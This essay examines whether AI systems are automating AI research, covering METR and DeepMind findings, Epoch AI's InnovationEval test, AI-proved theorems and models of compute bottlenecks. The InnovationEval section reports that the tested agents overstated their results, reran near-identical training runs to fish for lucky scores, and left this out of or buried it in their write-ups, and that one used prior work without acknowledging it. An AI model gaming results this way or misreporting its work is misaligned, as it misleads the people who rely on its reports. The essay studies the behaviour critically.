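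By the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug their successors, so the interview need not contradict the report. AI models may help with almost every task in a laboratory that still improves at its old rate, especially if new ideas are getting harder to find and the help only makes up for that. Something may also have changed between October and November, but the interview gives an executive's judgment rather than a measured trend like the report's.

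### A test of independent research

METR and Google DeepMind studied whole companies, where AI works alongside people. Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye describe, asks whether an agent can do a research project alone. The test has these steps:

1. The researchers pick a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The first was on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.
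2. They give the agent a strong existing method as a baseline, 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and ask for a new post-training technique, meaning a way to improve a model after pretraining.
3. The agent thinks of ideas, programs them, runs the experiments and writes up the result.
4. The researchers compare its gain over the baseline with the gain in the human paper.

If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, an agent whose method scored 55 would have achieved half of the human gain. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human gain on a generous reading, but its method also slowed training considerably. Comparing methods at similar training times and excluding improvements outside the scope of the task reduced the figure to 15%. The part that worked seems to have come from earlier methods available to Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

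Both agents reported more success than they had. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. The best of ten equally good runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was intentional. A person had to review the work to find out that it was worth little.

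GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, released while the study was under way, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial version of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having an idea and carrying it out both remain obstacles.

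The test was small, with one target paper and few models. It was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a human result already known to be successful. Many human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably also fail to invent something as good, though they would usually be expected to report that they had failed.

### Why these findings can coexist

A tool can greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace it. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 for programming and 40 for choosing experiments and judging results. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 46 hours, so the team works more than twice as fast. But an agent that can do only the programming would not finish any projects on its own. METR's result is compatible with a company whose researchers get this kind of speedup, and Epoch AI's result is compatible with an agent that can't complete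 projects alone.

The studies also covered different systems. Anthropic's staff had unreleased models and colleagues who could correct them, while InnovationEval tested public models working alone. Google DeepMind may have adopted the tools differently or had more trouble with the parts of the work that the tools don't speed up. The three results conflict only if METR's doubling means that AI already does research unaided, which METR did not claim.

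### What mathematics adds to the optimists' case

Anyone who dismisses the new forecast because of the old failures has to account for AI's recent progress in mathematics. Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Computers have checked the proofs of some of the year's other results. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate hard optimization problems. Scott Aaronson noted in his post "The Mathocalypse" that it included a formal version for the proof checker Lean. In November, Sophie Huiberts reported, OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture also passed Lean.

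A proof checker takes a statement and a proof in a formal language and tests whether each step follows by the rules. This makes it an unusually good fitness function. Checking a proof generally takes far less computing than finding one. A model can't get a faulty proof accepted by submitting it repeatedly, and a correct proof remains correct without being retested at a larger scale.

Besides an exact score that took little compute, success required good candidate proofs, which came from models that had learned from human mathematics and could break a long proof into smaller results. A proof of only 100 characters from an alphabet of 50 is one of about 10^170 possible strings, and a checker rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects nonsense. Blind search would therefore be stuck on one of Minsky's mesas, with no change in score to guide it. Learned proposals and a reliable score each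 make the other much more powerful.

Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that proof is only one part of mathematics, and sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a theorem mostly for the understanding it brings, while an AI company will use a training recipe that nobody understands. Shazeer's reference to divine benevolence suggests that Patel is right about the standards of AI research.

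Patel's example is the Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already seen how attention could spread training over more chips and carry information across long texts. A tireless machine that combined known ideas might have invented it sooner. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give this some support, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was large enough to show up even in small models. But most of the other improvements they measured were smaller than a factor of two. An agent looking for a gain of that size has to distinguish it from random variation between runs, then test whether it holds in a larger model.

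Some kinds of AI research are easier to score than others. A matrix multiplication program can be tested quickly for speed and correctness, which is why AlphaEvolve could improve one. Testing a new training method requires training runs, and there may be no reliable way to score a method for making models more honest. The success in mathematics is good evidence that AI will automate the first kind of work, weaker evidence for the second, and weaker still for the third.

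### Can more researchers replace experiments?

Even an excellent automated researcher needs chips to test ideas on. How far this limits progress is the main technical dispute behind the dates.

Let L stand for research labor, by people or machines, C for the computing available for experiments, and Y for how fast methods improve. Set all three to 1 before automation. One simple assumption is

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/L).

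If C stays at 1 and L grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to nothing and Y approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Unlimited labor at most doubles the output, because ideas pile up waiting for chips. Another common assumption, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function, is

Y = C^0.5 × L^0.5.

Here there is no cap. A hundred times as much labor gives ten times the output, on the theory that good researchers can always get more out of the same experiments. The table holds computing at 1:

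| Research labor | Output with a cap | Output without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.00 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | Unlimited |

The two formulas give nearly the same prediction for a doubling of labor but completely different predictions about an explosion. It will therefore be hard to distinguish them using data from a period when labor grew slowly.

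Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its study, used the second formula to estimate what the doubling at Anthropic implies. Progress comes from both more computing and better methods, so if computing grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Squaring a slightly wider range of 2 to 3 gives 4 to 9 times as much labor. She then allowed for ideas getting harder to find and arrived at very roughly 10 times. Anthropic staff had informally estimated that the internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra pictured each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

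Under the first formula, no amount of labor would be enough, because without more computing for experiments, automation could at most double the pace at which methods improve. If computing and methods normally contribute equally to progress, that would raise the overall pace by a factor of only 1.5. METR's confidence interval starts at 1.5, so taken at face value it is evidence against this particular cap. The estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, is below the cap. The cap would be higher if Anthropic had expanded its computing for experiments.

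Anthropic's code output provides a second check. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the other half could not be shortened, eliminating coding time would let the researcher complete twice as many projects and produce twice as much code, but not eight times as much. The argument holds only if a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as one from before 2025. If agents write longer programs, or code for ideas that nobody would have bothered to test, the eightfold increase is much weaker evidence of higher output. One commenter on Kwa's note reported testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before. Others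 at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the relationship directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they looked at research computing as a whole, labor seemed to be a good substitute for it, even better than in the formula without a cap. When they took into account that experiments may have to keep up with the size of the largest models, labor and computing seemed to be strong complements, which implies a cap. Data on four companies over ten years can't settle the matter, which depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. A laboratory can run a great many small experiments, but if they aren't a good guide, each useful experiment needs more computing as the models grow.

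Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software. They think this condition may well hold. Better methods also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, C in effect rises from 1 to 2, and the cap in the first formula rises from 2 to 4.

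Erdil accepts that such a loop is possible, but doubts that it would continue through many orders of magnitude. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale supports his doubt. A laboratory that tests on small models to save computing will undervalue the changes that matter most in large models, and will waste effort on some that stop helping at larger scale. More labor can reduce this problem, for example through better scaling laws, but nobody has shown by how much.

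### Questions for a forecaster

The history suggests several things to find out about any new claim that AI is automating its own development.

In InnovationEval, people set the search space by choosing the area of research and supplying the baseline, and the agent had to find only the method. A claim that a model "led" a project means more if the model also chose the problem and decided what would count as an answer. Gideoni and colleagues gained far more from restating a mathematical problem than from searching for its solution, so an agent that can't restate problems may miss the largest gains.

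What scores the results and who checks the score matter just as much. The index that METR used measures well-specified tasks, and a company that gives its agents a measurable target will probably improve faster on that target than on abilities nobody measures. Checking can also become the bottleneck. If a laboratory runs 1,000 agent projects a week and a person needs two hours to find out whether each result is real, checking them all takes fifty people working forty hours a week, however fast the agents are. Work on de Garis's machine was delayed because people had to specify its modules first, and reports like those in InnovationEval would cause the same kind of delay after the agents finish, because people would have to check them.

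A forecaster should estimate how many experiments the compute budget allows. If each training run takes 100 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours allows 30 runs. That is enough for blind search to find a solution if about one candidate in 30 is good enough, which corresponds to about five bits. An agent limited to 30 runs has to propose something good about one time in thirty or learn a great deal from each failure. Forecasts that multiply the number of AI researchers without multiplying the number of experiments omit this limit.

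Gains on small models need to be tested on much larger ones, with equal computing for the old and new methods. Context-First DeltaNet passed such a test, though most of its lead in retrieval disappeared. We can learn little from a laboratory's count of discoveries until we know how many of them it used in its main models.

Finally, a test needs a baseline. For an agent, a fair one is the same model making independent proposals with the same budget, or an ordinary optimizer tuning the existing method. A baseline for a whole company is much harder to find. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and nostalgebraist's objection shows the weakness of that comparison, since something else may have changed at the same time. Randomly assigning projects to teams with and without AI would be more convincing, though few competing companies would agree to take the tools away from half their staff.

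### Where the analogy may fail

The old cases could make a forecaster too cautious. Koza's computers became 13,900 times as fast, but crossover still swapped parts of programs at random. A language model's proposals, by contrast, get better with each generation. If the share of good ideas rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, a search needs a tenth as many experiments, which is the same gain as more than six years of Moore's law. Such a model can also work on its successor. None of the earlier methods had a comparable way to improve the source of its candidates.

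Negative results also go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better on their test than models would have a year earlier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR similarly say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some well-informed people have recently been too cautious in their forecasts. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

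The record is also short, and it consists of methods that became known partly because people promised too much from them. A forecaster who relied on it in 2019, after architecture search had compared poorly with random search in tests, would have had good reasons to doubt that more computing would produce machines that write programs and prove theorems. Those reasons were sound for search, but they would not have helped the forecaster predict what gradient descent was about to do.

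The analogy could also fail in the other direction, because much of what today's systems know about research comes from human papers, as did about half of ASI-Arch's ideas. Recombining known ideas may produce a lot of progress, as Patel argues, but nobody knows how much more it can produce once machines have used up the combinations that people left untried.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel explained that he thinks current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job and that this limits their usefulness. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear once automated research speeds up progress. That can happen only if AI systems can automate the research while they still have those weaknesses.
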